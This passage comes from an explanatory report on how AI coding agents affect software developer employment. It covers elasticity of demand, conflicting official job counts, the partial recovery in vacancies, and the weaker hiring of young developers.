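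Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps reach almost nobody. The number of apps with some audience could still grow, though. By a rough calculation, if monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200.

This evidence against elastic demand is weaker than it looks, because it covers the kind of software where cheaper development benefits customers least. Many apps are already free, and users have limited time to spend on their phones. Businesses, however, buy software to save money or earn more, so a cheaper program can be worth buying even if only a few employees use it. Demirer and colleagues could not observe software that companies buy or build for internal use. Their data also end in early 2026, and people may take longer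 than a year to find good new apps.

### A shortage of ideas

One objection to the optimistic argument is that firms may already have enough developers but lack good ideas, or managers with time to pursue them. Andrew Ng and Hannah Foxwell both report signs of this. If the people who decide what to build cannot handle more features, the invoicing company will build the same number with 20% less work. It will then need fewer people, even if its customers want to buy more.

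But the company can hire or train more people to make those decisions, and has a reason to do so as long as each decision leads to a profitable feature. The shortage should ease over time, though perhaps too slowly for developers who lose their jobs. High development costs may also partly explain a lack of ideas, since companies have little reason to consider a program that would cost $100,000 to build and save $90,000.

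New demand may also come from firms that never employed a developer. In *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first* (Collie, 2026), the head of the data consultancy P3 Adaptive contrasts his own hiring with Meta's decision to cut 8,000 employees and cancel 6,000 openings. Suppose a developer costs a small firm $150,000 a year and can build two programs a year, each worth $50,000 to the firm. The firm won't hire anyone, because the programs are worth only $100,000 together. If AI lets the developer build four, they are worth $200,000, and the firm hires its first developer.

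The number of firms near that point is unknown. Collie's company sells data and AI services, so it has more use for a developer than a typical firm of its size. An ordinary small business might prefer to buy a finished product or have an employee build a program with an agent.

### Software from people who aren't developers

Many people are now making software themselves, and the extra software they make creates no work for developers. GitHub had 100 million users in early 2023, 180 million in September 2025 and more than 225 million by July 2026, according to 极客公园's *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* (2026), a Chinese article about people who don't write code joining GitHub. It compares this with an estimate by the research firm SlashData that 36.5 million people worldwide write code for a living. Even if many users have several accounts, most must be doing something else for a living.

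Some of what they share is hardly software. The article describes a guide to living longer and wasting less money, which received over 27,000 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") in less than a month. The number of accounts also doesn't measure how many programs people build or use. OpenAI's figures on non-developers who use Codex are better evidence that people outside the profession now make software.

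The effect on jobs depends on what those people would have done otherwise. A shop owner who builds a staff rota instead of paying for a scheduling program takes revenue from a company that employs developers, but someone who builds a tool that nobody would have paid for does not. In the example with an *e* of 2, total work rises by 25%, so the gain would disappear if just a fifth of that work moved to people outside the profession. Tools that nobody would have paid for don't count towards that fifth.

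Homemade programs can also create work for professionals later. If the shop's rota has to connect to its payroll, or if it exposes the staff's home addresses, the owner may need a developer. Most small tools probably don't lead to such work, since people can abandon a program that took an afternoon to make.

### If agents also do the added work

The most serious objection is that agents may also do the new work that cheaper software creates. Bessen accepts that employment could fall if companies could produce software without human labour, but he expects them to need people in the near future to design products and check that the finished software matches the design. But Demirer and colleagues found that newer tools already help with steps after writing code, such as putting together a whole pull request. So the human work in each feature will probably keep shrinking.

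If *e* is above 1, this creates more jobs at first, because each reduction in human work lowers the price and brings in customers. The cost of AI limits this effect. Suppose a feature that used to take $100 of human work now also needs $10 of AI, and *e* stays at 2.

| Human work per feature | Price of a feature | Features bought | Total human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (before AI) | $100 | 100 | $10,000 |
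| $50 | $60 | 278 | $13,900 |
| $20 | $30 | 1,111 | $22,200 |
| $10 | $20 | 2,500 | $25,000 |
| $5 | $15 | 4,444 | $22,200 |
| $1 | $11 | 8,264 | $8,300 |

Total human work peaks when each feature needs as much spending on people as on AI. After that, cutting human work has less effect on the price, because most of the price is the cost of AI. Between the last two rows, human work per feature falls by 80% but the price falls by only 27%. Demand for developers could therefore rise for years and then drop quickly, and nobody could predict the drop from the growth before it. The peak would probably come much earlier than in the table. For the table to be right, customers would have to want 25 times as many features by the peak, and the history of cloth makes it hard to believe that *e* would stay constant over such a range.

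*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simulated labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. When the elasticity was 1.5, about 22 fewer people had jobs at the end of a run and unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. Of the lost jobs, 13 came from reduced hiring and the rest from dismissals. When the elasticity was 4, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points, and at 8 the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. AI did about a third of the work in every case.

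The simple formula predicts that jobs grow at any elasticity above 1, but workers in the simulation lost jobs at 1.5. AI could also fill the new positions that growth created, so firms had to expand much more for people to keep their jobs. The exact figures depend on how the researchers set up the simulation, which isn't specific to software.

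## Is total employment of software developers rising or falling?

Software developer employment is rising in the United States, though probably more slowly than before 2022. Bessen counted a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

A single month's figure is an unreliable basis for a trend, because official monthly counts by occupation come from a household survey that includes few developers, so the total fluctuates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* gives a developer labour force of 2.33 million, of whom 76,000 were unemployed. That leaves 2.25 million employed, and the February 2026 figure is 11% higher. From about 2.1 million in late 2022, employment grew by more than 5% a year if measured to February 2026, but by less than 3% a year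 if measured to the 2025 average.

More recent figures cover only broader groups of workers. TechServe Alliance's *IT employment posts modest gain in July as broader labor market cools* (2026) reports that the total number of American IT jobs, including support staff, grew by 23,662, or 0.45%, over the year to July 2026. TechServe Alliance is a trade association for IT staffing firms and uses official data. Such slow growth makes a continuing boom in developer jobs unlikely, but it doesn't indicate a collapse either.

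### Why the counts disagree

The official estimates differ by hundreds of thousands of people, because each one counts developers differently.

| Source | Whom it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | People who describe their work as software development | About 2.1 million (November 2022) | 2.25 million (2025 average), 2.5 million (February 2026) |
| Employer survey | Employees whom employers report as developers | 1.5 million (May 2022) | 1.69 million (May 2025) |
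| Census data on Data USA | People who describe their work as software development | 1.15 million (2018) | 2.02 million (2024) |

The 2022 employer figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023), and the 2025 figure comes from WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which republishes the Bureau's data. The two figures imply growth of 3% to 5% a year, depending on how the Bureau rounded the 1.5 million. The Bureau averages three years of employer surveys, so a fall that began in 2025 would hardly have affected the latest figure.

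Self-employment explains little of the gap between the household and employer counts. The Bureau's total for 2025, which includes the self-employed, is only about 30,000 higher than the employer count. Job titles probably explain more of the gap. Employers report about 187,600 testers and quality analysts, while the household survey counts only 72,000 testers. Many of the others presumably describe themselves as developers in the survey.

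Data USA, a site that republishes Census Bureau data, covers the longest period and shows developer employment growing 76% in six years. That probably overstates the rise, because the government revised its list of occupations around 2018. But all three sources show an increase, and population growth alone doesn't explain it. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that developers made up a larger share of Americans in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher.

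Payroll data look worse. Employers report their headcounts every month, and the government sorts the reports by industry, not occupation. Employment at software publishers grew 8.8% a year before the pandemic and 10.4% a year from February 2020 to October 2022, but has been flat since. Employment in computer systems design, an industry made up largely of IT contractors, has fallen by about 1.3% a year since ChatGPT came out.

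These totals include salespeople and accountants, and they leave out the developers who work at banks, manufacturers and hospitals. Only 39% of developers work for software publishers or in computer systems design, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Developer employment can therefore keep growing while total employment at software companies stays flat.

### Programmers became developers

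Employment of computer programmers has long been in decline. *Employed full time*, a series on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 352,000 in 2025. Almost 200,000 of those jobs disappeared between 2000 and 2003, two decades before AI could write useful code. The number fell from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, then partly recovered in 2025.

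The distinction that official statistics make between designing software and writing its code has mostly disappeared in practice. In many companies, the person who designs a feature also codes it and has the title of software engineer. When a firm gives 100 programmers that title, official statistics show 100 fewer programmers and 100 more developers, although the firm employs the same people.

This relabelling explains only part of the growth in developers. The number of full-time programmers fell by 70,000 between 2022 and 2025, while the number of developers rose by over 400,000 between late 2022 and February 2026. Even if every lost programmer became a developer, that would account for about a sixth of the increase. But the choice of label can still affect whether AI appears to be destroying coding jobs, because employment fell for programmers and rose for developers.

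### Slower growth after ChatGPT

One way around the problem of job titles is to group occupations by the skills they require. Crane and Soto (2026), at the Federal Reserve Board, did this in *AI and Coder Employment* using a Labor Department database that rates how important programming is to each occupation. They called workers in the highest-rated occupations "coders". Coders number about 5.8 million, or 3.7% of American workers. Software developers make up a little over a third of them, and the rest include programmers, web developers, network administrators and some scientists.

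The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth fell from 6.1% a year to zero. In other industries, it fell from 3.9% to 1.9%.

A slowdown like this could have nothing to do with coders. If they mostly work in industries that hit a bad patch in 2022, their numbers will suffer along with everyone else's. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had simply kept pace with their colleagues:

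expected growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … 

Here *s* is the share of all coders who work in an industry, and *g* is the growth of that industry's employment, excluding coders. Suppose 60% of coders work at software firms, where the number of other staff grows by 5%, and 40% at banks, where it grows by 1%. If coder employment kept pace with other staff in each industry, it would grow by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4%. If it grows by only 1%, the missing 2.4 points come from employers using fewer coders relative to other staff, not from weak industries.

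With this control, Crane and Soto found that growth slowed by about 3.2 points a year, compared with 3.9 without it. Slow-growing industries thus explain about a sixth of the slowdown. They roughly calculate that the country would have had about 500,000 more coder jobs after three years if the old pattern had continued. They don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of those people would have found other work, perhaps in jobs that now involve some coding.

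This is compatible with the record employment that Bessen reports. Bessen compares current employment with past employment, while Crane and Soto compare it with what it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. An occupation with 100 members that grows 1% a year sets a new record every year and has 103 members after three years, but it would have had 115 if it had grown 4.9% a year.

The two sets of figures also cover different groups, as software developers make up only a bit over a third of all coders. If the number of developers grew by 5% a year while the number of all coders grew by 1%, the number of other coders must have fallen by a little over 1% a year. If developers grew more slowly, as the 2025 average implies, the number of other coders stayed about level. In both cases, the number of developers grew faster than the number of coders overall.

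### How firm is the slowdown?

Crane and Soto's result held when they dropped the pandemic months, and also when they dropped 2022 and 2023. They ran the same test on the fifth of workers whose jobs involve AI least, where ChatGPT should have changed little. In most versions of that test they found no significant slowdown, but they found a small one when they left out 2022 and 2023.

The result is more sensitive to the choice of occupations. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders larger or smaller, most estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance. The evidence on timing is also mixed. The gap between actual and expected employment widened mainly from the middle of 2024, but a formal test found a break in the series in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that this break reflects the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival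 of AI. They found no break in coders' average wages.

The industry control is also hard to reconcile with payroll data. Crane and Soto's estimates imply that expected coder employment in the coder-heavy industries kept growing by nearly 6% a year after ChatGPT, which means that the number of other staff there was growing at about that rate. But payroll data for a similar group of industries, reported later in the same paper, show total employment falling by 1% a year. Coders are roughly a quarter of the staff in these industries, so for both figures to hold, the number of coders would have had to fall by nearly 20% a year, but it was flat.

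The comparison is rough because the two groups of industries come from different surveys. But people answering a household survey often describe their employer's industry loosely, and the payroll sample is far larger. If the payroll data are more accurate, weak industries explain more than a sixth of the slowdown, and perhaps most of it in the coder-heavy industries. The slowdown looks real, but how much of it is specific to coders is less certain than the 3.2-point estimate suggests.

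### Vacancies have partly recovered

Job advertisements fell much further than employment. The job site Indeed publishes an index of software development vacancies, set to 100 on 1 February 2020. According to Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026*, the index peaked at 233.8 in early 2022, fell to 61.1 on 17 May 2025 and averaged 79.4 in October 2026. Boot.dev sells programming courses and admits that it benefits from good news about jobs, but readers can check its figures against Indeed's. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* puts the index at 72.1 on 1 May 2026. Most of the recovery came in the past year, and it was still continuing in the autumn.

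By October, developer vacancies had risen 30% from their low but were still about a fifth below their pre-pandemic level and two thirds below their peak. The index of vacancies for all occupations stood at 103.9, slightly above its February 2020 level.

According to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, the recovery in developer vacancies began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in late February 2025. From then until mid-2026, developer vacancies rose by almost 15% while all vacancies fell by 7%. The Hiring Lab says only that the two events coincided, not that one caused the other. Still, the rise is evidence against the simplest version of the fear that agents replace developers, because agents became good during the same period.

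Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in developer vacancies between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, with some jobs in both groups. If advertisements rose from 100 to 118, about 13 of the extra 18 would be for senior developers and about seven would mention AI in the title. Most of the original 100 may have been ordinary jobs. Beginners have benefited little from the recovery.

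Job advertisements don't always lead to hires. LinkedIn's economists, cited by Boot.dev, measure hiring by tracking when members start with a new employer. In late 2021 software engineers were being hired at about twice the average rate of 2016. By December 2025 the rate was 7% below that average, close to the figure for all American workers.

Vacancies can fall by two thirds without employment falling, because companies advertise mainly to replace people who leave. For example, an employer with 1,000 developers might lose 150 in a boom year and hire 200. A few years later the job market is worse, so only 60 leave, and the firm hires 70. Hiring has fallen by 65%, but the staff is still growing, by 1% instead of 5%. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive in late 2025 that the technology job market was in "low-hire, some-fire" mode. That fits the combination of record employment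 and few vacancies, which is hard on people who don't already have a job.

### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

Developer vacancies fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, when AI tools could do little more than complete lines of code and answer questions. Several other changes affected software companies during those years.

In March 2022, the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, which had been close to zero for two years. Software is unusually sensitive to interest rates because companies pay developers now and earn the money back over years. Suppose the invoicing company can spend $100,000 on a feature that will bring in $130,000 five years later. At an interest rate of 1%, that future income is worth about $124,000 today, so the feature is a good investment. At 6%, it is worth about $97,000, and the company would do better to leave the money in the bank.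 Higher rates also make investors less willing to wait for returns, which further hurts young companies that depend on their money.

*Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, from the software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, attributes most of the fall in vacancies to higher interest rates. It also points out that software development was the only occupation in which vacancies more than doubled by 2022, though banking came close. Higher rates probably explain a large part of the early fall, but they explain the later period less well, because the gap that Crane and Soto found widened in 2024, after rates had stopped rising.

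Software companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, which Dorsey gave as one reason for Block's job cuts. When shops and restaurants reopened, people shifted some of their spending back to them from online services, and Google and Meta's advertising revenue fell in 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, ending another source of hiring. Ullrich thinks overstaffing after the boom still accounted for some of the weak hiring in 2025.

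Crane and Soto tested whether overhiring explains the flat employment in coder-heavy industries by comparing how fast each industry grew before the pandemic with how fast it has grown since 2020. Industries that grew quickly before tended to keep growing quickly, but a little less so. The coder-heavy industries have grown as much as that pattern predicts. This suggests that they hired several years' worth of staff in two years and have since been waiting for the need to catch up. If their employment stays flat for a few more years, however, it will fall below its earlier growth path, and overhiring will no longer explain the lack of growth.

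### A tax rule that made developers dearer

Until 2022, American companies could deduct research and development spending from their taxable income in the year they spent it. Starting that year, a 2017 tax law required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. The law usually treats developers' salaries as research spending.

Under the old rule, a young firm that earned $1 million and paid its developers $1 million had no profit and paid no tax. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it has a taxable profit of $800,000 and owes $168,000 at the 21% corporate rate, even though it has no money left. It can deduct the rest in later years, so for a large, profitable company the rule mostly affected cash flow. For a small firm, it could affect whether the firm could hire another developer, especially when borrowing had become expensive.

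Economists disagree about how much the tax rule mattered. Of the two studies that Crane and Soto cite, one found that companies cut research spending, and the other, which covered more firms and years, found no cut in the research companies did themselves. Growth in coder employment also slowed in industries that do little software research, where the rule should have had less effect. The rule was probably a minor cause of the slowdown. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, two months after developer vacancies reached their low, and the change may have helped the recovery a little.

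### Other countries

Australia has had similar growth. *Australia software programmers hit record 216,000 jobs* (Salivio, 2026) reports an analysis of official labour force data by the company Adaca. The number of software and applications programmers rose from 68,000 in 2006 to 189,000 in 2025 and 216,000 in 2026. The latest increase, 14% in a year, is so far above the long-run average of 5.5% that some of it is probably survey noise. Australian statistics use "programmers" for the people American statistics call developers, so these figures aren't comparable with the American figures for programmers.

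The best recent evidence for Britain is about job adverts and isn't specific to developers. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) combines official counts of online job adverts with AI exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or help with. Since ChatGPT's release, adverts have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others. But the relationship between exposure and adverts was already shifting before then, and exposure is strongly correlated (0.82) with whether a job can be done from home. The larger fall in exposed occupations could therefore be due to the end of the remote-work boom as easily as to AI.

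In Indeed's data, software development's share of all vacancies has been rising in most of the large, rich economies that the Hiring Lab follows, except Germany and France. The growth is most consistent in English-speaking countries. The Hiring Lab suggests that employers there may have adopted AI agents earlier, but those countries' close ties to the American technology industry could also explain the pattern.

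### What the official projections assume

In its *Employment Projections*, published in August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers to grow by 10%, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. Over the same period, it expects all jobs to grow by 3.5% and computer and mathematical jobs by 7.3%. The Bureau expects demand for developers from new AI products, robots and connected devices, and companies worried about security.

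The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 10% projection is well below its earlier ones. For developers, testers and quality analysts together, it projected growth of 25% for 2021 to 2031, 17% for 2023 to 2033 (a figure still listed on the careers site MyFuture) and 15% for 2024 to 2034. The latest projection is about 1% a year, roughly the pace that Crane and Soto found for coders since ChatGPT's release. The Bureau still expects employment to grow, but it no longer expects a return to the growth of the 2010s.

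Any such projection assumes that the next decade will resemble the recent past, with technology changing developers' work at a moderate speed. A ten-year average would not show a sudden drop late in the decade, which could happen if agents also do the added work. The Bureau projects that employment of computer programmers will decline by 7.3% by 2035, which is surprisingly mild given that the number of full-time programmers fell by 22% between 2015 and 2025.

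## Why are young developers faring worse than experienced ones?

Young developers are faring worse mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Experienced developers can stay in their existing jobs when the job market is weak, but new graduates need to be hired. The best evidence on this age gap covers all work that AI could affect, not just software development.

### A gap that opened after 2022

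*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. This is enough to separate people by both age and occupation, which the monthly household survey can't do reliably.

The three economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 rate each occupation's tasks. A task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software built around the model. An occupation with ten tasks, of which four count fully and four count half, scores 0.6.

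Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no widespread job losses from AI. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by about 10% in the other three.

For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their number had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations, there would have been 110, so the shortfall was 19%. It had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and the number of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

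### Young software developers

The 19% figure covers the two most exposed groups of occupations, which include accountants, receptionists, lawyers and customer service staff as well as programmers. Together, these groups accounted for 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues chart software developers separately in an appendix but give no figure for them. *Pulling Up the Ladder*, published in the personal newsletter Building in Public in May 2026, before the latest version of the Stanford paper, put the number of developers aged 22 to 25 at close to 20% below its late-2022 peak. That is a fall in the number of young developers, while the 19% is a shortfall against young workers in less exposed jobs. If the number of young people in less exposed jobs rose by 10%, a 20% fall among developers would be a shortfall of about 27% (1 − 0.80/1.10). Young developers have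 therefore probably done worse than young workers in exposed jobs generally.

The monthly update of the same data shows a similar pattern. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* reported large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for all older groups.

### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

Lower hiring shrinks an age group faster than a whole workforce, because people also age out of the group. Suppose a firm has 100 developers aged 22 to 25. Each year about 25 of them turn 26 and another ten leave, so the firm must hire 35 young developers to keep the number steady. If it hires only 28, the group shrinks by 7% in a year. Those who turned 26 join the next age group, which can keep growing for some time.

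Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and separations have both slowed for all ages since 2022. Separations of young workers slowed at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so dismissals can't explain why young workers in exposed occupations are faring worse. The difference comes from hiring, which fell further for young people in those occupations. Similarly, when German factories adopted robots, the loss fell mostly on people looking for their first job. However, Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations in California.

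Pay has hardly changed in response to AI. Base salaries changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in software. Young developers' pay even grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a while. This may only be because firms stopped hiring their lowest-paid beginners, which raises the average even if nobody gets a rise.

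### How much of the gap might have other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and that they have not measured AI's causal effect. They name several weaknesses, some of them serious.

**The trends began before ChatGPT.** Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed, between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. By November 2022 it had fallen back to where it started, and it has since fallen by another 17 points. The economists reply that a return to normal should have stopped at the earlier level. This is a good argument against attributing the whole decline to the end of the boom. It is weaker against causes that came with the pandemic and stayed, such as remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners.

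**Education accounted for half or more of the gap in two samples.** In the first, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed. The gap narrowed to 9 points when the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. In the second sample, which starts in 2021, the same comparison reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, and it was no longer statistically significant.

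The better figure depends on why graduates are struggling. If recent graduates are less well prepared because the pandemic disrupted their studies, the smaller number is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is good at the things universities teach, controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure, and the larger number is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two as the ends of a range. They also found a similar divergence in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, so graduates' difficulties can't fully explain it.

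In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI widened by only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and these sectors include software publishers and IT contractors. They differ most on education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its answers explains some of the difference. The payroll figures are therefore fairly believable for software, but they probably overstate the gap for young Americans as a whole.

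**Estimates from comparisons within firms are fragile.** Young people in exposed jobs may happen to work at firms that are cutting back on everyone, so the economists compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm. The shortfall was about 7% for the most exposed group and 11% for the second most exposed. When they reran the specification from their August 2025 version on corrected and extended data, the estimate for the most exposed group fell from about 11% to 5% and was no longer statistically significant.

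Outside critics have proposed other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed overhiring or remote work. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argued in June that beginners are struggling because firms are neither hiring nor firing much. This would hurt young people in jobs exposed to AI more than most, because many of those jobs require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21.

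They also have replies to the other critics. Controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed the 18-point gap by a tenth of a point, and controlling for remote work left it at 15 to 17 points. Leaving out all computer occupations made almost no difference, so a slump confined to technology jobs can't have produced the result. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune. That is a fair argument against temporary causes, but remote work isn't temporary either.

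### Fewer junior vacancies, and higher requirements

Online vacancies for junior developers in the United States fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones between the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after, according to *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026). The paper used a collection of nearly all American online vacancies, and counted a developer vacancy as junior if it asked for three years of experience or less and senior if it asked for four or more.

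The comparison is relative because vacancies for both junior and experienced developers were falling. The number of developer vacancies in the economists' sample fell by 58% between October 2022 and October 2023. Some employers may have stopped stating an experience requirement for junior jobs, which would explain some of the missing junior vacancies, since the share of advertisements with no stated amount of experience rose from 30% to 35%. The economists got similar results when they predicted the missing requirements from the rest of each advertisement.

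They then looked at two sets of other jobs:

- In mechanical engineering, which requires a similar education but more physical work, the balance between junior and senior vacancies did not change noticeably.
- In other computer and mathematical occupations, junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones too, by about 14%. The fall for software developers was a further 11% to 13%.

The second result suggests that something specific to software was going on, but also that beginners were losing ground in computing generally. Together, the two falls imply that junior software vacancies dropped by about a quarter relative to senior ones, well above the 14% to 15% from the main comparison. The size of the effect is evidently less certain than that narrow range suggests.

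Employers can also shut out beginners by asking for more experience in the same job. The average experience required across vacancies can rise for this reason, or because more of the vacancies are for senior jobs. Westby and colleagues separated the two effects. The average rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Practically all of the increase came from higher requirements within the same job titles, while changes in the mix of jobs accounted for about 0.01 years.

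An average increase of four months in required experience is small, but it can matter to a graduate who has none if a job that required no experience now requires a year.

AI skills did not protect beginners. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior developer vacancies asking for AI skills fell by 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior ones fell by only 9%. Westby and colleagues also report that junior vacancies shifted towards problem solving, communication and attention to detail. The evidence for this shift is weak, because they extended a one-year trend in a straight line and compared the actual figures with it. For interpersonal communication, the extended trend implied that junior jobs would make up none of the vacancies asking for the skill.

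The bigger problem is that the year after ChatGPT's release was a bad one for developers, and employers tend to ask for more when many people are looking for work, as Modestino and others found in earlier research. Mechanical engineers are an imperfect comparison, since software was the only occupation in which vacancies more than doubled during the boom, and so had much further to fall. The fall in junior vacancies also appeared almost at once, when firms had barely begun to try the chatbot. The Stanford lab says on its dashboard that, under the strictest controls, declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, and that causes other than AI probably explain the earlier ones. Westby and colleagues' estimate, which ends before 2024, is good evidence that beginners lost ground to experienced developers in the slump, but much weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

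### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) uses American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. It counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. As in the payroll data, most of the fall came from slower hiring.

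This evidence is more directly tied to AI, because an exposure score describes an occupation, not what a particular employer does. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that already planned to run with fewer, more senior people may also be more likely to hire AI specialists early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem for all studies of this type, and add that firms may cut hiring in anticipation of AI before they use it.

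### Why beginners' work is easier to hand over

Companies have traditionally given new developers small, well-specified tasks, partly because a senior colleague can check the result quickly. Novati's *The Extinction of the Junior Engineer* describes a manager at a mid-sized software company who had stopped hiring juniors. She used to assign tasks such as connecting up a form on a web page to people with six months' experience, but she no longer had that work to give. This is one anecdote from a newsletter, but it is easy to see why a company would make that choice.

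Say a senior developer at the invoicing company needs half an hour to describe a small task and half an hour to check the result, whether a junior or a coding agent does the work. A junior on $75,000 a year who takes a day to do it costs the company $300. If an agent does it for $10, the company has no reason to give the work to the junior, unless it cares about what the junior learns from it.

A vague task, such as finding out why customers keep misunderstanding the payment reminders, requires knowing which customers complain, why the reminders are worded as they are, and what broke the last time a colleague changed them. An agent can help with each step, but someone who knows the company has to direct it and notice when its answer is wrong. Agents need more of this direction as they do more work, so AI can make experienced developers more valuable and beginners less so. Westby and colleagues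 make a similar argument, and point out that senior developers already spend much of their time on review, design and helping colleagues.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the difference as one between codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, and tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Beginners mostly have codified knowledge, which language models can also learn from text. To test the idea, the economists had an AI model score more than 7,500 job titles on how much they rely on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older people's grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The second result remains after controlling for education, but the first disappears, so differences in education may explain it.

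A more direct test uses Anthropic's data on whether users of its chatbot Claude hand over whole tasks or work on them together with the AI. In occupations where handing over whole tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 points less. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for people over 40. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. However, the data cover only one company's users and describe occupations rather than employers.

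### Helping beginners is not the same as hiring them

Early trials of coding assistants seemed to show that young developers would fare better than experienced ones. Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained more from Copilot, and people at Procter & Gamble who used AI managed better without a colleague's expertise. If AI gives beginners some of a senior's knowledge, we might expect companies to hire more of them, since they cost less to employ.

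This need not happen, partly because the amount of beginners' work may be limited. If AI raises each junior's output by 50%, the company needs a third fewer juniors unless it finds 50% more small tasks. The optimistic argument about demand depends on this kind of strong response to lower costs.

The trials also tested assistants, whereas an agent can do the task without the junior. When it can, the relevant comparison for a junior with AI is a senior with several agents, rather than a junior without AI.

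The advantage of experienced developers depends on what agents still do badly. If agents learn to navigate a company's systems and check their own work reliably, experienced developers could lose some of that advantage. Nothing in the payroll data up to June 2026 suggests that this has begun.

### What graduates face

Recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering had an unemployment rate of around 7.1%, according to Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (September 2026). Graduates in philosophy and art history were more likely to have a job. Among all software developers in the labour force, about 3.3% were unemployed in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The two rates cover different kinds of groups, since the first is based on field of study and the second on occupation.

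The Associated Press attributes graduates' high unemployment rate partly to the large numbers who enrolled during the coding boom. A small increase in the number of graduates can raise unemployment sharply. If 96 graduates compete for 93 jobs, about 3% are left without one. If the class grows to 100 and the number of jobs stays the same, 7% are. The unemployment rate more than doubles even though employers want as many graduates as before.

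Colleges told Associated Press that most graduates eventually find work, and that smaller businesses now do more of the hiring. One graduate, Jack Zemke, sent hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote the use of AI. A year later he moved to an AI start-up. The shift away from large employers fits Westby and colleagues' finding that the relative fall in junior vacancies was about 20% at the largest firms and 13% at the rest.

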